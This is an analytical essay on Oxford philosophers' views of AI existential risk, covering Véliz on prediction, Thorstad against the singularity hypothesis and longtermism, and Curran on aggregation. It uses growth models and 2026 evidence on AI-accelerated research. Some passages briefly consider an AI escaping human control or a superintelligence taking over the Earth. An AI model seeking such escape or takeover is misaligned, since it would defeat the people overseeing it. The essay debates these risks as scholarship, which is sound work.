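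In that essay, Harcourt is also more open to uncertain futures than Tasioulas was. He tells of a king of Prussia who, when offered a railway, asked what it mattered whether he got to Potsdam a few hours earlier or later. The railways were built anyway, and people came to want speed because of them. Harcourt expects AI to change what we value just as deeply. Future generations may care about something different from what we call privacy, and nobody can yet predict how. He concludes that many of today's questions in AI ethics are attempts to shape the future as much as to apply fixed standards. If he is right, the line between present harms and speculative futures is much less clear than proponents of the distraction argument assume.

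Harcourt doesn't extend this to extinction, which neither piece mentions. His emphasis on human fault resembles another argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens our existence only where people are careless, greedy or malicious, and that because we already have reason to correct those failings, we needn't spend much on superintelligence scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues cite Carissa Véliz, Harcourt's colleague at the institute, as one source for its premises. She warns that AI may do what people tell it to do rather than what they should have told it to do.

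Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings are dangerous. People can also cause a problem that they are then unable to reverse. Settlers brought rabbits to Australia, for example, and admitting fault did not reduce the rabbit population. Harcourt could accept both points, since he is writing about where the blame belongs and makes no claim about how much danger we are in. Russell's example of King Midas would suit Harcourt's theme, because the king's own wish ruined him.

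After becoming the Oxford institute's director, Harcourt was billed to chair *Is AI a threat?*, a panel held by the Royal Institute of Philosophy, a London charity where he is also academic director. The listed speakers included Vallor and Priyanka Suresh, a data scientist who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. The panel's first question was "What is the most serious risk to humanity posed by the development of AI?" This was more open than the 2023 panel's question, which was whether people overrated the existential threat. The announcement doesn't give Harcourt's own opinions, and they can't be inferred from the questions.

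Harcourt's own account of the agenda is still about human beings. In *AI, the potter's wheel and the human capacity for invention*, written for the opening events at the Schwarzman Centre in April 2026, he describes AI as a product of humanity's "irrepressible but double-edged inventiveness" and says that how to think about this ethically is central to the institute's work all year round.

Others around the institute have begun to use the vocabulary of AI safety while keeping the institute's older priorities. In March 2026 its staff helped organise a lecture by the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. Summerfield (2026) said in his abstract that the most pressing question in AI safety was "artificial influence", the many ways AI can sway what people buy and how they vote. He based this on experiments with current systems, which he said were already highly persuasive and good at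 forming one-sided relationships with users.

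## Whether forecasts of superintelligence deserve trust

John Tasioulas called existential risk from AGI "highly speculative", but he said little about how to judge forecasts of a technology that nobody has built. Two philosophers connected with the institute have worked on that question. Carissa Véliz, who teaches there, argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that people often make forecasts to gain power. David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, argues that the arguments for expecting AI to improve itself explosively are weak.

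Neither Véliz nor Thorstad speaks for the institute. The institute's announcement, *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, presents the book as her own "bold and original account". Thorstad was only a visiting fellow, in Trinity Term 2026 (Oxford's summer term). The Global Priorities Institute, where he used to work, published the first version of his paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

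### Forecasts as veiled commands

Véliz starts from the idea that facts concern what has already happened, so no claim about the future is a fact. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied sentences that do something instead of describing something, such as a priest's "I pronounce you husband and wife". She told Warburton in *The best books on Prophecy* that predictions sound like descriptions but are "closer to veiled commands". Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is in effect telling students not to study computer science. Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy* quotes the book: "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge."

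In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz gives the example of Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window after the man correctly predicted a death at court. The king first asked when the astrologer would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live. Véliz thinks technology executives who predict the future of technology are likewise "doing marketing, not science".

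She accepts some forecasts, and in The Creative Process' *The Fight for the Future* she explained why she still checks the weather. Clouds don't react to what forecasters say about them. We can also check a weather app's record. If it rains on about 60 of every 100 days for which the app gave a 60 per cent chance, we have a reason to trust it. Forecasts of superintelligence have neither advantage, because people react to them and nobody has a record of getting them right.

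### How belief can make a forecast come true

Suppose a hiring program predicts that a woman will be a bad employee and rejects her. If other employers use much the same program, they reject her too. She stays unemployed, and the company that sold the program can count its prediction as correct. Véliz described a case like this on the institute's podcast, in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026). A country can suffer in the same way when a financial agency predicts that it will go bankrupt and investors take their money out.

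An executive who predicts that everyone will soon use AI for everything can help make it true, because companies that fear being left behind will buy AI. Forecasts of superintelligence could work the same way on a larger scale. Investors who believe that one company is close to building it will fund its attempt, and rival companies and governments will hurry to catch up. This is no reason to dismiss the forecasts, because even an unfounded forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as when a false rumour starts a run that empties a bank.

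In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 657* (2026), Véliz advises people to treat unwelcome forecasts as "invitations for defiance". Most people who warn about extinction would agree, since they hope their warnings will prove wrong. In her conversation with Warburton, she accepted that a prediction can be a warning. She also praised Hannah Arendt's remark that it makes no sense to argue with a murderer about whether his intended victim will live, because the right response is to rescue the victim. Someone who fears superintelligence could use the same example to argue for safeguards.

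### What Véliz says about extinction

Véliz fears that the idea of extinction stops people from thinking. She told Caroline Green on the podcast that once someone raises it, everybody else says "whatever you say, whatever it takes". She mentioned unnamed philosophers who had argued for total surveillance so that nobody could prepare a catastrophe unnoticed. She objected that this would require a totalitarian state, and that such states tend to murder some of their own people. A permanent worldwide state of that kind would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, so people who worry about existential risk have good reason to share her fear.

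She was dismissive of the danger from superintelligence. "All of it is extremely speculative," she said, and she added that machines much smarter than people were a distant prospect: "We're very far away from that." She compared the fear to being afraid of a calculator because it is better at sums, although human intelligence is far wider than arithmetic. But unlike a calculator, AI can help people build better versions of it, and by October 2026 it was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

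The claim that superintelligence is "very far away" is also a forecast, and Véliz herself says that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going. She cited the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on scientific discoveries, and fully predicting a discovery would require having already made it. If he is right, this counts against confidence that superintelligence is distant as much as against confidence that it is near. The argument still allows for rough probabilities, just as a drug company can estimate from earlier trials how many of its compounds will work without knowing which ones.

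Véliz advises preparing instead of predicting. According to SuperSummary's *Prophecy*, a study guide to her book, her example is aircraft, which engineers build to withstand events they can't predict individually. Engineers still need some idea of how strong gusts get to decide what the wings must survive. To prepare for a loss of control over AI, a government might require hospitals to be able to run without AI and companies to be able to shut it down. Her advice therefore supports some precautions against loss of control, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

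### What the singularity hypothesis claims

Thorstad has a narrower target than Véliz. He accepts for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes what is supposed to happen next, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis by three claims:

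1. The general intelligence of AI systems will grow because they improve themselves.
2. This growth will accelerate, and will go on accelerating for a sustained period.
3. It will continue until there is a fundamental break in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Supporters of these forecasts often have in mind intelligence far beyond the human level. Two of them set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times that level. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a hypothetical machine that is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

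The second claim is stronger than it sounds. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most supporters expect faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve heads towards infinity at a fixed date. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, and becomes infinite at the end of that month.

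Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while and then stop. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and growing more slowly. So Thorstad wants reasons to expect AI's improvement to keep accelerating while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. Evidence that it is accelerating today would not be enough, and he thinks we should give the hypothesis low credence until he gets those reasons.

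### Why growth might slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at the same pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more people and money into research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites economists' estimate that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, after 52 years, the same pace of discovery would take 16 times as much research. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face this problem too, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

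He also expects bottlenecks. If a job takes ten hours and AI cuts nine of them to almost nothing, the job still takes at least an hour, so it can't get more than ten times faster. Someone still has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity, and nobody can make all of that thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Physical limits are a further obstacle. When Thorstad wrote, the transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that can damage the circuit. These limits show that today's chips can't shrink for ever, but not that intelligence is close to its limit. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows far more efficient thinking than any data centre now achieves.

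Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, but only linear gains in performance. However, the chess gains are linear only when measured in Elo ratings. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad is right to ask supporters what they mean by a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but his own evidence also depends on how ability is measured.

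### When falling returns stop an explosion

Suppose a laboratory's AI scores 100 on some scale. The first doubling of research effort adds 50 points, the second adds 25, the third 12.5, and so on. After ten doublings, the laboratory is putting in 1,024 times its original effort and the score is 199.9. It would be 600 if every doubling had added 50 points. With these shrinking gains, the score will never pass 200, however many more doublings follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses the same reasoning to argue that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

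But returns might fall less steeply, and in an intelligence explosion the research effort also grows, because better AI does more research. Suppose AI does all the research, every doubling of its ability also doubles the speed of its work, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each doubling takes under different assumptions about how much harder it is than the one before. In the last column, a quarter of the initial work is experiments that AI can't speed up because the laboratory has a fixed number of chips.

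| Doubling of ability | Work triples each time | Work grows by half each time | Work grows by half, with experiments at a fixed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 11.3 |
| Third | 27 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Fourth | 40.5 | 5.1 | 13.9 |
| Fifth | 60.8 | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| Sixth | 91.1 | 2.8 | 24.9 |

If the work needed for each doubling is triple that for the last, progress slows immediately. If it grows by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. Progress would then explode even though good ideas keep getting harder to find. But experiments that can't be sped up are enough to prevent this, because they soon take up most of the time.

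So Thorstad's fishing argument can't refute the hypothesis without further evidence about how fast research gets harder. He acknowledges that several models of an explosion already include falling research productivity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an explosion: AI must improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and its thinking must be able to substitute for computing power in research. Thorstad's bottleneck argument is stronger because it addresses the second condition. Even so, the laboratory in the last column would have AI 64 times as capable in under eight years, which might be dangerous even if it isn't a singularity.

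### The case for an explosion

Thorstad also argues that supporters have given too little reason to expect any of this. Chalmers relies on the claim that designers' ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to their own intelligence. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker could then design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent again. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is little evidence that such returns would last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and couldn't have designed a computer.

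Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the speed of progress is the design effort going into AI divided by how hard AI is to improve. If effort doubles and difficulty halves, progress is four times as fast. Bostrom gives several reasons why the difficulty might stay low. For example, developers could improve a system by training it on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks it supports only a limited improvement, because developers can't get the same gain from the library twice.

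These are good criticisms of the two philosophers, but they leave open whether someone else could make a better case. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the published version, which is easier to defend. He still thinks "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, he accepted that others had since built models in which an explosion happens.

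In the same interview he complained about people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI reaches human level without accelerating growth. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. That is fair, but most arguments for existential risk now need only something like the weaker claim. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, requires AI that does people's work better and more cheaply, not AI that is a thousand times as intelligent.

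### The evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had given METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check the estimate.

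This is evidence of acceleration, and of the cause that Good predicted. But Thorstad rejects this sort of local evidence when Chalmers uses it, because one change of pace doesn't establish that others will follow. Suppose the models' abilities used to double every six months and now double every three. The pace might double again, stay where it is, or slow down when the easy gains run out. Only repeated doubling of the pace would fit the singularity hypothesis. But even if the pace stayed the same, abilities would grow about a thousandfold in two and a half years, so it would be little comfort that they weren't accelerating further.

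Well-specified tasks are also only part of research. Researchers must judge which questions are worth asking, and that judgement is harder to assess than whether a program runs faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested some of this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert, because it chose its experiments well. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continues, a chip shortage may slow research less than is assumed in the last column of the table, since AI would need fewer experiments.

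Google DeepMind's initial evidence pointed the other way. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. This is what one would expect from Thorstad's bottleneck argument, since a company can automate most of its coding and still progress at the old pace if coding wasn't what held it back.

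However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said at the end of November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released several models since early October, so each statement could be true of a different period. AI might also help a company release models more often without making capability grow faster overall. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and Véliz would point out that Kavukcuoglu has a product to sell.

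Her suspicion also applies to a statement Anthropic made that month in its share-sale documents. The company said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A company that wants investors has a reason to predict rapid progress. But METR said that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. If so, anyone who discounted the report as hype would have underestimated the acceleration even more.

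Thorstad suggested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that test how well a system learns new skills, as one possible measure of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version in May 2025. In November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This makes it much harder to say that AI is very far from human abilities. But because scores stop at 100 per cent, the test can't show whether growth will continue far beyond the human level, which is the part of the hypothesis that Thorstad doubts most.

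### Low credence and precaution

A government must decide whether to require safety tests for advanced AI even if it declines to name a probability. Requiring them is a bet that they are worth the cost, and requiring none because the future is unknowable is still a bet that they won't be needed. A government can, however, limit how far ahead it looks. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about long-term forecasts, confined his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

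Precautions can also be justified against a catastrophe that probably won't happen. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that runaway AI will kill everyone, and some safeguard would reduce that chance by a hundredth of its size. With 8 billion people alive, the safeguard would save 800,000 lives on average. Somebody who gives the singularity hypothesis low credence, as Thorstad recommends, could accept the 1 per cent figure and support the safeguard. If the chance were one in a million, the same safeguard would save 80 lives on average, and a government could probably find a better use for the money. Thorstad's arguments are good reasons not to expect an intelligence explosion, but they don't establish that its probability is closer to one in a million than to one in a hundred.

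Véliz could answer that precautions have dangers too, and a more harmful precaution does need a better forecast to justify it. Her answer works well against total surveillance, which would do certain and perhaps permanent harm to prevent an uncertain one. It is weak against safety tests, incident reports or a reliable way to switch a system off, because these do little harm by comparison and a government could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

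Thorstad would answer by pointing to other uses of the money. He told Into AI Safety that donors can save a life now for about $5,000, and that effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more away from such work towards AI safety. He has some credibility because he was arguing against his funders' priorities. Effective altruists largely paid for his post at Oxford, and he held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley. A non-negligible risk doesn't by itself justify spending, since the money also has to reduce the risk, and the hundredth in the example above was only an assumption. A donor with $5 million could save about 1,000 lives at Thorstad's price. To decide whether AI safety is a better use of the money, she would need at least a rough forecast of what it would achieve there.

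## Whether future people give extinction overriding weight

A donor who compares AI safety with malaria nets usually counts only people who are alive or soon will be. Longtermists think the donor should also count later generations, who could outnumber the living many thousands of times over if humanity survives. They conclude that preventing extinction should come before almost anything else.

Two philosophers listed on the Institute for Ethics in AI's team page have published objections to the longtermist argument. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. Emma Curran (2025) disputes whether we may add up tiny benefits to huge numbers of people, though she accepts the arithmetic in *Longtermism and aggregation*.

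Thorstad and Curran both developed these objections with support from the field they criticise. Thorstad, the institute's visiting fellow in the summer of 2026, had earlier spent three years at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre that closed in 2025. He said in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. Curran has been a departmental lecturer in ethics at Oxford since 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Emma Curran*. She wrote the first version of her argument at Cambridge, with funding from the Forethought Foundation, which supported research on global priorities. GPI published it as a working paper, Curran (2022), *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*.

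### The argument from numbers

The longtermist argument goes roughly like this:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, a vast number of people will probably live in the future.
2. Their lives matter as much as ours.
3. We can lower the chance of extinction, if only slightly.
4. The expected good of doing so, which is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability, is far greater than that of almost anything else we could do.
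5. We ought to do what has the greatest expected good.
6. So preventing extinction should outweigh most of our other aims.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its best-known form. He asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

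The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cautiously estimate that 100 trillion people are still to come, assuming ten billion people a century for a million years. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives on average. At $5,000 a life, which Thorstad gives as the cost of saving one through the best health charities, that reduction would be worth half a billion dollars.

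A few philosophers reject step 2 and give future welfare less weight, but when a person lives seems a poor reason to care less about them. If our buried waste poisons a child in 200 years, that child will suffer as much as one it poisons today. A more serious doubt is whether creating happy people is good at all, as opposed to making existing people happy. Someone who thinks it isn't can reject longtermism at this point. Thorstad grants both assumptions so that his objection still works against people who hold them.

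### What one safer century is worth

Longtermists often combine their argument with high estimates of existential risk. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a high risk usually makes prevention less valuable, even though it seems to make prevention more urgent.

He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

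*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity will probably not last long. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose a treaty cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and changes nothing afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself, worth *v*, and a future worth another 4*v*, or 5*v* in all. The treaty raises the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.82, so the expected total rises by 0.1*v*, from 4*v* to 4.1*v*.

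If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, surviving this one would be worth 50*v*, but cutting the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. This increase again adds 0.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, whatever the initial risk, so even eliminating it adds only *v*.

If ten billion people live in a century, a tenth of its value is still the value of a billion lives, and a government that could achieve that should do so. But the model undermines the claim that even a minuscule reduction in risk beats everything else. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth a hundredth of one life, and helping several people out of poverty might well do more good.

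Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. Thorstad calculates that if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 49,950*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20 per cent. Longtermists could also hope to make every future century safer. At 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries at once adds about 0.56*v*. High risk limits the gain in both cases, because people who survive one dangerous century immediately face another.

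### Whether the danger will pass

The best longtermist answer is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation might go through a "time of perils" between learning how to destroy itself and learning restraint. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and cutting its risk from 20 to 18 per cent adds about 20*v*, which is 200 times as much as before.

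The table shows how much the same cut adds for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards. The figures follow from Thorstad's formula and are multiples of *v*.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

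So the dispute depends on whether the risk will soon fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad compares two patients. One has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend and will probably live a long life if she survives it. The other faces the same daily risk for a year. It makes sense to spend heavily on getting the first patient through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

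Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall and finds them all weak. The first is Ord's hope that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that if a country with a twentieth of the world's people came to care about everyone in the world, its reason to prevent extinction would grow about twentyfold, which is not nearly enough. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have less need of further consumption. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone who learned to steer asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it. The third is that colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord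 puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. Colonies would offer less protection from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, since it could probably reach Mars without much difficulty.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad says in a footnote that the subject is too big for one paper, which is fair, but many people who worry about AI expect the risk to fall for a reason like this. The idea is awkward for anyone who shares the institute's concern with self-government, because an authority strong enough to keep extinction risk near zero for thousands of centuries might be impossible to vote out.

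Longtermists also don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. The cut then adds 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Thorstad's criticisms are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass, but only someone almost sure that it won't would arrive at his modest figures.

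### Mistakes in the published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to estimates that longtermists have published. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. This reduction is larger than it sounds because Bostrom is counting the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to average less than about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. People alive today can't bring that about, because thousands of later generations would also have to keep the risk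 down and we have no way to make them.

Another mistake is to consider one danger without the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 per cent. On the most favourable of their three models, it could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. But people who escape a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, Thorstad calculates, the cost rises to at least $50. If the programme makes only this century safer, it rises to at least $250, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. The case for prevention is again stronger if the total risk is low. At 1 per cent, the same model gives a cost of $13 to $50 even after both corrections, which beats the charities, but the other two models give at least $1,800.

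Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists count how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, when they should count how many are likely to be born. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the number is still falling. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, compared with 50 million billion in MacAskill's picture of the future.

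This correction is the largest and the least secure. It extends a few decades' trend over many centuries, and Thorstad objects when people do that with progress in AI. He admits that such projections may be wrong, but argues that even a partial recovery in birth rates would leave the population far below what the planet could support. He also points out that digital minds might multiply in a way that people don't. Longtermists who count such minds might then have to put the safety of digital minds ahead of human safety, a conclusion he leaves readers to judge.

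### Many small claims against one large one

Curran would object even if the future held 50 million billion people. She asks us to imagine a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, though stopping it will make all the passengers late. It seems clear that the bystander should stop it, however many passengers there are. But if the passengers' inconvenience adds up, then with enough passengers the bystander should let the man die. Tasioulas's example of the Christians and the lions has the same structure, with spectators in place of passengers.

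Aggregation means adding up different people's claims, so that many weak claims can together outweigh a strong one. People who reject aggregation altogether compare individual claims in pairs and give priority to the strongest. Under limited aggregation, which Curran calls partial aggregation, claims can add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the claim on the other side. For example, ten people who would otherwise be paralysed can together outweigh one who would otherwise die, but even a billion passengers who would otherwise be late can't.

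Curran adapts an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to decide whether a small risk of death is relevant when someone else faces certain death. A person's claim to avoid the smaller harm is relevant only if they would be entitled to refuse to bear it to spare a stranger the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him if he crosses. He ought to cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain death.

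Suppose a hospital can spend its money either to save a woman who will otherwise certainly die, or to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of ten billion people who will live later. Without protection, 10,000 of the later people would die on average, so anyone who adds up the harms will choose to protect them. On Curran's view, each of them can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. None of these complaints is relevant to the woman's, so on this view the hospital must save her.

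Whether this ignores 10,000 real deaths depends on how the risk is spread. If each person runs a separate risk, as with a rare disease, then almost certainly about 10,000 people will die. We don't know who they are, but each of them will lose as much as the woman would. Philosophers can therefore side with the later people if they judge "ex post", by what happens to whoever turns out to be affected, but not if they judge "ex ante", by each person's prospects beforehand.

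Extinction differs from a rare disease because either everyone dies or nobody does. The chance that all ten billion people die is one in a million. The hospital can't tell the woman that it is letting her die to save 10,000 others, because it will almost certainly save nobody. Curran concludes that even philosophers who judge ex post must discount each of the ten billion complaints almost to nothing.

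| How to decide | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected deaths | Protect the ten billion | Protect the ten billion |
| Limited or no aggregation, judged ex ante | Save the woman | Save the woman |
| Limited or no aggregation, judged ex post | Protect the ten billion | Save the woman |

### Ten thousand expected deaths

People who judge acts by their outcomes will say that 10,000 expected deaths are worse than one, however the risk is spread. They can also question the train example. Most of us sometimes drive to save time when walking would be safer, so we already accept a small risk of death for convenience.

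Repeating the hospital's choice makes it look worse. If a million hospitals each faced it, each risking a different one-in-a-million catastrophe, and all followed Curran's reasoning, they would save a million patients and leave ten billion people with a 63 per cent chance of dying. Nobody who might be one of the ten billion would agree to that policy, though each hospital could defend its own decision.

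Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* considers a similar problem. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can remove the danger or pay for one patient's life-saving treatment, but not both. Surely the government may remove the danger, but Curran's argument seems to forbid this. She says this implication is hard to accept.

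She answers that we should judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects many cities from floods, earthquakes and eruptions can reasonably expect to save somebody eventually. It also knows that building codes and evacuation plans work when disaster comes. She thinks longtermists can't say the same, because we have so little control over the distant future that they would need an impossibly large number of projects to expect one to succeed.

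Curran admits that this answer has gaps. For example, it could justify a useless project because the project belongs to a programme that is worthwhile as a whole. Her contrast is convincing for attempts to improve life in the year 10,000, but less so for preventing extinction this century. An AI system that escaped human control in the 2030s would be a near danger, like the volcano, even though its effects would last for ever. Nobody yet knows whether safety tests and off switches work as reliably as evacuation plans, but that is a question about engineering rather than our power over the distant future.

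Another response would be to ignore probability when deciding which claims are relevant. The ten billion would then have claims against death, just as the woman does, and these could be added together before being discounted for their improbability. Curran replies that this rule would forbid airlines to fly over an island with one inhabitant, because a plane might fall on him and no amount of convenience to passengers is relevant to a death. This is a good reply, since any workable ethics has to allow people to impose very small risks on each other.

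Curran also makes an assumption that favours longtermists. She treats the number of future people as fixed, so the ten billion will exist and can complain if we endanger them. But if humanity dies out this century, they will never be born, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could have a complaint. Most of what longtermists fear losing is such lives, and an ethics based on people's claims may give them no weight.

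She still believes that a plausible moral theory must require us to save the man on the track and at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks. But she suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

### What people alive today have at stake

Even if Thorstad and Curran are both right, an AI catastrophe could still kill the people who are alive now. Thorstad says his models do little to challenge precautions that are worth their cost for present people alone. The safeguard that cuts a 1 per cent risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent, would save 800,000 living people on average. A government could spend $4 billion on it, or $5,000 a life, and do as well as the best health charities without counting anyone unborn.

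Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that some people now argue for worrying about AI without being longtermists. He still thinks the focus on extinction from AI is a mistake, but for other reasons. He considers the risk low and believes lobbying over it provoked a backlash that also blocked rules on present harms such as deepfake pornography and fraud.

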